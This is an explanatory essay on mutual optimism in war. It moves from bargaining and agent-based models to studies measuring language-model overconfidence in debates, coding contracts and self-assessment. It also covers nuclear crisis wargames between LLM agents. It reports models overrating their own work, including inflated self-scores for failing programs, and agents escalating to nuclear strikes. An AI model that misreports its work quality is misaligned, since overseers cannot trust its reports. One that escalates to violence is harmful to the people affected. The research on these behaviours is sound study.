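Mutual optimism seems easiest to explain when two sides are close in strength, but Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities, by one common measure, when it invaded in February 2022, and Ukraine still chose to resist. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, asks how both sides could rationally expect to succeed despite such unequal strength. He notes that most Western analysts also expected a quick Russian victory. Vladimir Putin's confidence proved wrong, but that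 alone doesn't show he was irrational.

In Debs's model, each side is unsure of both the other's military strength and its resolve, meaning how much it is willing to suffer. An opponent's refusal to back down is therefore harder to interpret, because it may come from strength or only from resolve. As a result, two strong sides can stay optimistic even though each sees that the other is ready to fight. This bears on the dispute over Fey and Ramsay's theorem.

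The two sides in the model can also hope to succeed in different ways. The stronger side makes an offer in each of two rounds. Its first offer is harsh, because it hopes that the weaker side's army will collapse in the first round if the offer is refused. The weaker side refuses because it hopes to survive that round and then get a better offer from an opponent tired of the war. Suppose the stronger side puts the chance of a collapse at 70%. The weaker side knows that its army is better than it looks, so it puts its chance of surviving at 60%. If it survives, it thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent will tire. That gives it a 48% chance of success by its own estimate, and the two sides' estimates add up to 118%.

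The prospect of a collapse also makes the stronger side more willing to risk war, because it will not have to make concessions later to a defeated opponent. Asking both sides only whether they would win the first battle would miss much of the weaker side's optimism.

Debs uses Ukraine to introduce the puzzle and doesn't test the model on it. The statements he quotes from Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky were public, and both men had reason to sound confident. His main case is the Pacific War. In 1940, the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's. Before a conference in September 1941, Japanese officials thought it almost impossible to make the United States surrender, but they did not rule out American public opinion turning against the war after Japanese victories or a British surrender.

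That describes a slim hope. If American leaders had put their chances at 95% and the Japanese had put theirs at 15%, the total would have been 110%. That excess of 10 points is too small to rule out a deal when war would do both sides serious damage. Debs's evidence for American aims comes mostly from Franklin Roosevelt's statements in 1943 and 1944, long after the war had begun, so it can't show what American leaders expected beforehand. Debs also acknowledges that other scholars think Japan fought because it feared a long decline under American economic pressure. A country with that fear might choose war without being optimistic.

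## Simulations: why overconfident states can prosper

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many small programs, called agents, follow fixed rules and affect one another. Historians have to infer what leaders believed, but a researcher using such a model can set each agent's overconfidence to an exact value. The researcher also writes the rules, and so knows everything that can make an agent attack.

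Two models published in 2011 show how overconfident leaders and states can do better over time than those who judge their own strength more accurately. This is surprising if overconfidence leads to needless fights and lost wars.

### A map of fifty states

Dominic Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman built the first model, in *Fortune Favours the Bold*. Its map is a grid of 900 provinces divided among 50 states, each with a capital. A state's military strength is its resources. It starts with 10 units per province and collects one more unit from each province every turn.

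Each state also has a confidence factor, α, which multiplies its own strength when it decides whether to fight. A state with 100 units and an α of 1.5 acts as if it had 150. An α of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means underconfidence. The researchers drew the starting values at random, with a median of 1, so about half the states began overconfident and half underconfident. All states see their neighbours' strength correctly. If they instead accepted an overconfident neighbour's inflated estimate of its own strength, they would back down, and overconfidence would automatically be an advantage.

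All the states move at once. Each calculates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the one it has the best chance against, provided that chance is above 50%. A state fighting several wars divides its resources among them, sending more against larger enemies. The attacker's chance of winning depends on its share of the resources the two sides commit to the fight, and an equal share gives even odds. Combat uses true strength, so α affects only the decision to attack.

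The winner takes one neighbouring province from the loser. If that province contains the loser's capital, the remaining provinces become independent states and inherit the loser's α.

Suppose a state has 100 units and its weakest neighbour has 120. If the state is unbiased, it counts 100 of the 220 units as its own, or 45%, and stays at peace. With an α of 1.5, it counts 150 of 270, or 56%, and attacks, though its real share is still 45%. Every extra war that overconfidence causes is like this one, against an opponent that an unbiased state would judge to be stronger. The researchers therefore started from the hypothesis that overconfident states would die out.

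Overconfident states usually took over the map. Most runs ended with a single state in control, and the median α of the survivors settled well above 1. In one example run, the surviving state overestimated its strength about fourfold. Only about one state in twelve starts with an α that high. However, extremely overconfident states did badly, and the most successful states were moderately overconfident.

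The researchers also ran the model 50 times with each of 162 combinations of settings. The median α at the end was always above 1, but it ranged from 1.05 to 3.09. Where it was close to 1.05, underconfident states probably won nearly as often as overconfident ones.

| Change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Different map sizes, map edges, numbers of states, decisiveness of combat or spread of starting confidence | Median α at the end still above 1 |
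| States attack only with a chance well above 50% | Overconfidence does even better |
| States attack even with a chance below 50% | Underconfidence does better |
| Fighting uses up resources on both sides | Overconfidence prevails only while the cost is fairly low |

The last change matters most for a theory of war. In the 162 combinations, the only loss from a war was the province that changed hands. The researchers then made each side also lose resources equal to a fixed fraction of what its opponent had committed, whoever won. The higher this fraction was, the less confident the surviving states were.

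### Why the overconfident states won

Part of the explanation is what the researchers call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, so more of them are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row and become large. Larger states have more resources, which makes their next war easier to win. Suppose 25 overconfident states each have a 3% chance of being the last one standing, and 25 cautious states each have a 1% chance. The last state standing will be an overconfident one 75% of the time, even though each overconfident state has a 97% chance of being destroyed.

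Overconfidence looks good here partly because the model's scoring gives second place very little value, as the winner's bonus did in the diamond game. A government that wanted to survive and did not care about ruling the whole map might judge the same record a disaster.

Overconfident states also end up attacking the same neighbour without planning to. Suppose two states with 60 units each border a state with 90, which is the weakest neighbour of both. An unbiased state would leave it alone. If both have an α of 1.6, each counts its own strength as 96 and attacks. Because both attack, the victim has to split its forces and send 45 units against each attacker's 60, so both attackers have the better odds even though each overestimated its own strength.

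This effect also depends on the model's rules, which don't let states form defensive alliances. The researchers acknowledge that such alliances could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They argue that defenders, unlike attackers, need an agreement to combine and are tempted to leave the fighting to others.

The third reason is that overconfidence partly offsets a high attack threshold. If states attack only when they see at least a 75% chance of winning, an unbiased state will pass up a war that it would win 70% of the time, but an overconfident state will fight it.

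### When it pays to overrate oneself

Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler published a simpler model the same year. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that one takes it without a fight, and if neither does, nobody gets it. If both claim it, they fight. The stronger one wins the prize, and both lose something by fighting. An individual claims the prize whenever it judges itself stronger. It estimates its opponent's strength with some error, and it may also overrate or underrate its own. Individuals that gain more leave more offspring, which inherit their bias.

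To see why overrating oneself can help, suppose an opponent looks 10 units too strong half the time and 10 units too weak the other half. The prize is worth 100 points, and each side loses 40 points by fighting. Everyone judges their own strength correctly except one individual, who overrates theirs by 1 unit. This changes that individual's behavior in only two situations.

In one case, the opponent is between 9 and 10 units weaker but looks slightly stronger. An unbiased individual would back off, but an overconfident one claims the prize. Half the time, the opponent backs off and the overconfident individual gets 100 points. The other half, they fight and the overconfident individual gets 100 − 40 = 60 points, for an average of 80.

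In the other situation, the opponent is between 10 and 11 units stronger but looks almost equal. The overconfident individual claims the prize, the opponent always claims it too, and the individual loses 40 points.

The two situations are about equally common, so a bias that gains 80 points in one and loses 40 in the other will spread. If fighting cost 80 points, the bias would gain 60 and lose 80, so it would not spread. In general, the bias spreads if the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting, because it gains the prize minus half the cost in one situation and loses the full cost in the other.

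Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, give the same threshold of 3/2 for either-or errors of this kind. If the errors vary continuously, the threshold is 0.7. Overconfidence can then be advantageous even when each side would lose more by fighting than the prize is worth, because some opponents back down. A National Geographic article illustrated the model with an island whose oil is worth $100 billion and a war that costs $10 billion, a ratio of ten.

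Overconfidence that benefits an individual may harm the population. In the example with a cost of 40, an individual benefits from being slightly more overconfident than everyone else until the bias reaches 10 units, as long as large differences in strength are no more common than small ones. Once everyone has this bias, two individuals who differ in strength by 10 to 20 units fight half the time and collect an average of 60 points between them. Without the bias, they would never fight, and the stronger would take all 100. More evenly matched pairs gain a little from the bias, 60 points instead of 55, because someone always claims the prize.

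### Attacking without hostility

In both models, agents attack more when the researcher raises their overconfidence and changes nothing else about them. They have no hostile preferences, even when they keep starting fights they lose.

An unbiased state can attack as often as an overconfident one if it accepts worse odds. In the map model, a state with an α of 1.5 overrates its strength and is willing to attack any neighbour less than one and a half times as strong as itself. An unbiased state that attacks whenever it has more than 40% of the combined resources would attack the same neighbours on the same turns.

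Agents can also misjudge the value of the prize. In a simulation of animals competing for food, *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* found that selection favoured animals that overestimated the food's value, either always or when hungry. Such an animal may fight too often even if it knows its exact chance of winning.

### A bias that corrects a bad rule

It is unclear why selection should produce a false belief if accurate states with a bolder decision rule would behave the same way. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that accounts based on the benefits of overestimating success in conflicts are "still lacking in crucial regards". They distinguish cognitive biases, which distort beliefs, from outcome biases, which lead to worse results. A cognitive bias can be part of the best available way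 to decide.

Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, traces the disagreement to an assumption about the decision rule. Johnson and Fowler start with a rule and ask which bias makes it work best, whereas Marshall and colleagues want to derive the best rule first. Under Johnson and Fowler's rule, an individual claims the prize only if it thinks it is stronger than its opponent, whatever the prize and the cost of fighting. But with a prize of 100 and a cost of 40, fighting an opponent who is certain to claim the prize is worthwhile at any chance of winning above 40%. An individual that could weigh its chance of winning against the prize and the cost would not need to overrate itself. Overconfidence helps in the model partly because it offsets the rule's excessive caution when the prize is large.

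Johnson and colleagues accept that individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model behave like fully informed, rational individuals who adjust every decision for risk, but argue that real brains can't easily keep track of all the probabilities and potential losses. A fixed bias may be quicker, use less energy and be easier to evolve from what the brain already has. Natural selection can also get stuck with a workable solution if every small step towards a better one makes things worse.

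This is a reasonable argument about animals, but neither model tests it, because neither lets agents choose a better but more demanding rule. It is also less convincing for governments, which can hire analysts. Still, the criticism does not refute the models' main result that when agents decide by a fixed and overly cautious rule, those that overrate themselves can do better than those that don't.

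### What selection for results can preserve

In the models, competition need not remove overconfidence. Selection acts on results, so an inaccurate estimate survives if the actions it leads to bring better results on average, or occasionally bring very large gains. Overconfidence can therefore help the side that has it, as in Menuet and Sekeris's war of attrition.

Johnson and colleagues extend the argument to organisations and machines. Their example is a smoke alarm, which engineers make sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. If a developer trained software agents by keeping the ones that won the most territory, instead of directly rewarding accurate forecasts, the winners would not necessarily be well calibrated.

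Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman say that learning would not change the result, because states that copied successful neighbours would only spread overconfidence faster. But a state could also learn from its own defeats that it had been overrating its army. They did not test this kind of learning, which might change the result.

Neither model includes bargaining, which is a more serious limitation for the theory of mutual optimism. States on the map either attack or do nothing, and Johnson and Fowler's individuals can't divide the prize. An overconfident agent therefore never misses a settlement that would have been better than fighting, which is the loss that matters most in Fearon's account. Bargaining might make overconfidence less successful for this reason. It might also make it more successful, since *Fortune Favours the Bold* suggests that an overconfident state could extract larger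 concessions. The map model also omits bluffing. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) found that when the two evolved together, bluffing tended to reach a higher level than overconfidence.

Both 2011 models show that overconfidence can be an advantage. They don't measure how overconfident any real population is, or whether overconfidence caused any real war. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite research showing that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and half of them since 1500, and more than half since 1945, though losing doesn't prove that those states were overconfident. Johnson and his colleagues think the rising costs of war have probably made overconfidence harmful to states.

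Johnson and Fowler speculated that prizes had been valuable enough, relative to the cost of fighting, for humans to evolve a tendency to overconfidence. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, point out that the same model produces underconfidence when prizes are worth little relative to that cost. They tested students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada on mathematics and on reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Each student spread ten coins or tokens over ten bands to show where they thought they ranked, and those with coins kept any they had placed in the right band. Whether the students were overconfident, accurate or underconfident depended on the task, the population and whether money was at stake. These results count against a fixed human tendency to overconfidence, but they don't test the model itself, because the students were not deciding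 whether to fight for a prize.

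## Measured confidence: do language-model agents expect to win?

In the simulations, the researcher sets how overconfident an agent is. A language model has no such setting, so researchers ask it to state its beliefs as numbers, which is called elicitation. They have done this mainly with debates and programming tasks. Only the debates yield win estimates, meaning a model's estimates of its chance of beating an opponent, because a model completing a programming task has no opponent.

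Developers replace their models every few months, so a finding about the models of early 2025 may not hold for those of late 2026.

### Debates that both sides expected to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten models between February and May 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two models argued opposite sides of a motion, for example that the G20 countries should have to join a single carbon market. Each wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private scratchpad.

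Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself, and they told it that its opponent was equally competent. In one of these, they also told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they made the bets public.

| Set-up | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both above 50 at the end | Both above 75 at the end |
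|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 95% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that the odds were 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 62% | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 93% | 33.3% |

The paper's best-known figure is that both sides claimed more than a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates between different models. Across all 240 debates, the share is 32.5%. Elsewhere the paper gives 61.7% as the share of all debates in which both sides claimed more than a 50% chance, but its results table puts that share at 87.5%. The lower number seems to leave out debates in which one side claimed between 51% and 75% and the other claimed more.

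Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to claim such high chances. But each debater had read only its own speech when it placed its first bet, so two that had both written strong speeches could each reasonably expect to win, even though only one could.

If private information were the only cause, however, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should still add up to 100% on average over many debates. In debates between different models, the average total was 146% after the opening speeches and 167% at the end. A difference in skill between the models can't explain the excess, because it raises one side's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's. The debaters also had little private information left by the end, since each had read every speech except its opponent's closing one.

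The rise during the debate is also a sign of bias. An unbiased debater's estimate may go up or down as it reads more, but it should not go up on average, because a debater that expects its estimate to be higher later should raise it now.

This argument doesn't depend on knowing who won, which matters because Prasad and Nguyen decided that the AI judges' verdicts were too unreliable to check individual bets against. The panel gave 72% of the debates between different models to the side opposing the motion and agreed unanimously in only 38% of them.

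Telling models that their odds were exactly 50% removed the initial bias on average, but not in every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 36 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max at 43, while others began above 50. Gemini and Qwen-Max then rose to 54 and 62, which accounts for about half of the average increase from 50.0 to 57.1, so part of that increase corrected initial underconfidence. o3-mini began and ended at exactly 50. The effect of stating the odds is also less certain than it looks, because the paper's printed instructions for the public bets include the 50% odds too, although according to its main text they were only implied. If the printed instructions were the ones used, models in that set-up began at 63.5 despite being told the odds.

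In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, about the same as models debating copies of themselves. The debaters' estimates varied much more than the models' estimates.

### Whether the bets were beliefs

The betting rules gave the debaters no reason to bet their true estimate of their chance of winning. According to the paper's appendix, each started with 100 tokens. The winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser lost its bet. If this means that the winner gained both amounts, a debater with a 60% chance of winning should have bet all 100, because each token it bet would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 tokens on average. If it means that the winner got its own bet back and gained only the opponent's, the best bet was always zero.

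At least one model took the incentive into account, writing in its scratchpad that its copy would surely bet high, so it should bet the maximum. This kind of reasoning doesn't seem to have been common. Prasad and Nguyen used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare the bets with the scratchpads. It classified only 3% of bets in debates between different models as higher than the reasoning supported, and about 12% of private bets in debates between copies. A payment that rewards accuracy, like the one for predicting the judge's award in the lawsuit experiments, would have avoided the problem.

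The debaters' instructions may also have raised their confidence. The rebuttal had to include a section on why the debater's side was prevailing, and the closing speech had to explain why any lost arguments did not undermine its case. Each model therefore placed its bet just after writing the case for its own victory. Taking a side also biased the plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit experiments. A researcher could test how much of the bias comes from the role by having a copy of each debater read the same speeches, without arguing for either side, and estimate the odds.

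A remedy from the lawsuit experiments also partly worked with language models. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent could win as well as why they would, confidence rose by 3 points during a debate between copies of the same model, from 67% to 70%, instead of by 11. The two sides' final estimates still added up to 140%.

Models responded less to information about their opponent. In another variant, the instructions described the opponent as highly skilled, although it was actually a copy of the same model. Opening bets averaged 63.9, almost the same as when the instructions described the opponent as an equal. This description should have lowered at least some estimates, even though a model might regard itself as highly skilled too.

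### Acting on an inflated estimate

An overconfident estimate matters for fighting only if it affects what an agent does. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested for this effect in programming work, using Llama, GPT and Claude models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first showed each model 1,140 short Python problems and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one, warning that a wrong prediction of success could have serious consequences. In a separate session, the model tried to solve them. All the models overestimated how many they would solve, though most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

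In the second experiment, each model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which it could still see when considering later offers. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the problems it could solve would average $4.50.

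Some models learned to turn down contracts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, not because they got much better at telling which ones they could complete. Even after eight offers, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. The instructions helped the models that learned, because they described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

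Acceptances fell much more than the estimates did. This can happen when many estimates are just above the level at which a model accepts, so a small drop changes many decisions. A small drop in confidence can likewise decide whether two sides fight. In the 100-point example, two sides that each put their chance of winning at 75% can't reach a deal, but at 70% each they can agree on an even split.

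### How the test of rational choice worked

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the choices made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped the offers by the model's wealth at the time, w, and in each group looked for the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A model with a threshold of 60% accepts when it estimates its chance of success at above 60% and declines when its estimate is lower. Nearly all the decisions fitted such thresholds.

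The thresholds then gave them each model's utility function u(w), the value it places on having w dollars. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good. If p is the threshold, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale is arbitrary, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values from the thresholds. Suppose the threshold at zero dollars is 60%. Then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5, and losing a dollar is one and a half times as bad as gaining one is good. If the threshold at one dollar is also 60%, u(2) is about 1.67, so the second dollar is worth two thirds as much as the first. All the models were risk-averse in this way. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%.

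Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models acted approximately as expected-utility maximizers whose estimates were too high. They cite the fact that every utility function rose with wealth as evidence of rationality, but their method guarantees this. The equation makes the value of each extra dollar equal to (1 − p)/p times the value of the one before, which is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The evidence for rationality therefore depends on whether a threshold fits each model's decisions, which is a weaker test than it sounds. A model that accepts almost everything will fit a very low threshold whatever its estimates are. Each model also gave its estimate just before its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the estimate.

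The models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates, as we would expect if the estimates guided the decisions. If language-model agents choose fights the same way, correcting their win estimates should make them fight less.

Later studies of games disagree about how far this extends. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often failed to turn their beliefs into the best action, even after stating those beliefs. But *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about its opponent influenced its moves in most of the repeated games tested. For example, a model facing an opponent that always cooperated sometimes mistook it for another type in the early rounds and cooperated when defecting would have gained it more. Acting on a belief also takes more reasoning in such games, because a player has to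 work out the best reply to an opponent, while a contractor only has to compare a probability with a threshold.

A model's beliefs can also be least reliable when it acts on them. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a form of chess in which each side can secretly choose which of its pieces the opponent must capture to win. Each turn, a model chose a move and stated where it thought the opponent's hidden piece was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures while at least 50% sure it was taking the hidden piece, and was right about one of them.

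Selection is part of the explanation. A piece a player can capture is usually one the opponent has left exposed, and is unlikely to be the one the opponent most needs to protect. A careful player would allow for this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of the fifteen models in another study that Joshi cites, so other models may do better. Still, an agent's win estimates could be reasonable on average but badly wrong when it decides to attack.

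### Confidence during and after a task

In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software problems, with up to 70 commands allowed per problem. As in the debates, the models estimated their chance of success repeatedly, in this case after every command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering predicted their success no better than the others.

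*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder problems. One agent tried to solve each problem, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code. In some reviews of the finished code, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

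| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate before | Three quarters of the way through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

According to the paper's summary, some agents that succeed 22% of the time predict 77% success. These figures are for Gemini 3 Pro reviewing finished work. Its forecasts were even more overconfident, averaging 99%.

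Confidence fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. By the last checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident. The fall was of little use for predicting success, because estimates dropped by similar amounts whether the agent was about to succeed or fail. The two studies used different models and problems, and in the later one the agent giving the estimate was judging another agent's progress. An agent may be more sceptical of another agent's work than of its own.

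Looking for bugs brought the final estimates closer to the truth for all three models. It lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates by about the same amount for code that worked and code that failed. Kaddour and colleagues could correct that model's estimates more accurately by adjusting the numbers afterwards, without asking it to look for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for code that failed and 5 for code that worked, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the search found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

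In a dispute, lowering every win estimate by the same amount makes deals easier to reach, but it also leads the stronger side to concede too much. An agent that looks for weaknesses in its own position may lower its estimate only when that estimate is too high.

### Models of late 2026

Most of the more recent measurements still show overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods it compared. The confidence scores were useful for ranking tasks by difficulty but not as probabilities.

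In October, *Blind Spots* (2026) reported forecasts that models made before starting two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models forecast lower success rates on the harder tasks, but their actual success rates fell by more.

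One of the newest models with published self-ratings of this kind usually underrated itself. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code and then score their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently scored itself too high, and gave itself scores in the mid-90s for some programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

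Opus 5 may not be any better than Sol at estimating its own scores, though. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on the first attempt, compared with 82.0% for Sol, so it had almost no room to overestimate. Moore and Healy found that people also underestimate their scores on easy quizzes. When both models did very badly on one large program, both estimated their scores at about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5. These were small preliminary experiments, and the models were estimating scores for finished work, not their probability of success.

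Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not report self-scores for the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they asked those two models and Sol how long they would need for each of 222 tasks. Most of the forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. A model that is optimistic about the quality of its work may therefore be pessimistic about its speed.

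### An opponent who can be bargained with

A model can overrate its own work without expecting to beat a rival. Kaddour and colleagues had two models estimate the chance that their own and each other's code was correct, using 25 examples. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own code 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both greatly overestimated their own code, but both rated GPT's code higher, and GPT had solved more of the problems. If the two had been deciding whether to compete, there might have been no mutual optimism.

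The debates did compare two sides, but the debaters could not settle by conceding, proposing a draw or dividing the tokens, so a high estimate never lost them a deal. The contracts come closer to a choice between fighting and settling, because a model could decline and keep its money, but no one could improve the offer.

The debaters also never had an offer refused, and in a negotiation a refusal can be a sign of the other side's strength. They became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments, but we can infer little from this about how they would respond to a refusal, because both sides in a debate argue as hard as they can whatever their chances.

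An agent may be much less biased when it can calculate its chances than when it has to judge its own skill, even if the model is the same. When the instructions stated the odds, the private opening bets averaged exactly 50. A debater usually has to guess how a judge will compare two speeches, but an agent in a wargame may know how many troops each side has and how the rules decide a battle.

Even if the debate figures carried over to fighting, some disputes could still be settled. Suppose two copies of a model dispute 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting, whoever wins. At their average opening estimate of a 64% chance of winning, each would accept 44 points, so they could settle. By the close of the debate their average estimate is 75%, and each would demand 55 points, which together exceed the 100 available. Arguing first might therefore prevent a deal that the two agents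 could have reached at the start.

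## Crisis games: do language-model agents fight because they expect to win?

In a crisis simulation, unlike a debate, language-model agents can attack an opponent. Researchers have run many of these simulations, but no study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked agents to estimate their chances of winning and then recorded whether they attacked. The simulations can still show whether agents fight when optimism about winning could not be a cause, and how easily other factors change their decisions.

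In the best-known early simulation, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that the countries chose from 27 actions and that all five models escalated unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

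In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Neither account mentions win estimates. The models in both studies are long out of date, and later ones range from very restrained to very aggressive, depending on the game.

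### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, an agent first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and its own forecasting ability. It then predicted the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

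The agents chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a value, which the agents could not see. Complete surrender was −95, returning to the starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a nuclear threat against cities was 850, and full nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and the bigger the gap, the more it gained. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. If a game with a deadline ran out of time, the side with more territory won.

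| Model | Won and lost, no deadline | Won and lost, deadline | Average forecast error | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 points | expected 6 points too much aggression |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 points | expected 43 points too little |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 points | expected 55 points too much |

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Its average action rose from 78, just below a full-scale conventional assault, to 200, above deploying nuclear weapons near the front.

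At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three games reached full nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

No agent chose any of the eight options that conceded anything, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules explain much of this. An agent that chose a lower option than its opponent lost territory, and the scenarios included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or bring down the government. Both sides lost forces by fighting, but those losses did not count in deciding the winner. The agents also had no way to divide the territory by agreement.

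In the bargaining model, this is a dispute in which fighting itself does almost no harm to either side and the prize can't be divided. Two agents trying to win could fight even if both estimated their chances correctly.

### What the opponent will do, and who will win

Payne recorded 90 pieces of data per turn, including forecasts, confidence in those forecasts and ratings of the agents' own abilities, but he does not mention any estimate of the chance of winning. The closest measure is the forecast of the opponent's next action. GPT-5.2's forecasts were optimistic in that its opponents usually acted more aggressively than it predicted.

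Mispredicting an opponent's next move is a different error from overrating one's chance of victory. Suppose two agents both predict that their opponent will move nuclear weapons to the front, but the opponent launches a nuclear strike instead. One agent had put its chance of winning the game at 30% and the other at 80%. Both made the same forecast error, but only the second may have been overconfident about winning.

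The two errors can also affect behaviour differently. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to show restraint, was restrained itself, and lost. Gemini expected more aggression than it met and often acted aggressively itself, which might reflect fear more than confidence. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but GPT-5.2's record shows that an agent can be too optimistic about its opponent without attacking more.

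Underestimating an opponent's aggression can still lead to war. The Tsar refused to make real concessions in 1904 because he did not believe Japan would dare to attack. But he might have refused even if he had expected an attack, since Russian leaders also thought they would almost certainly win.

The size of the forecast errors is hard to interpret because the ladder's values are unevenly spaced. Mistaking a diplomatic protest for all-out conventional war is an error of 97 points, about the same as mistaking a nuclear threat against cities for the final warning one step above it. GPT-5.2's game against itself probably also makes its average look better. That game supplied about 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

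Some of the agents' written reasoning sounds overconfident about winning. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that it was "close to total victory" and suggested that its opponent's resolve might be cracking. It expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it feared Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that turn, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war.

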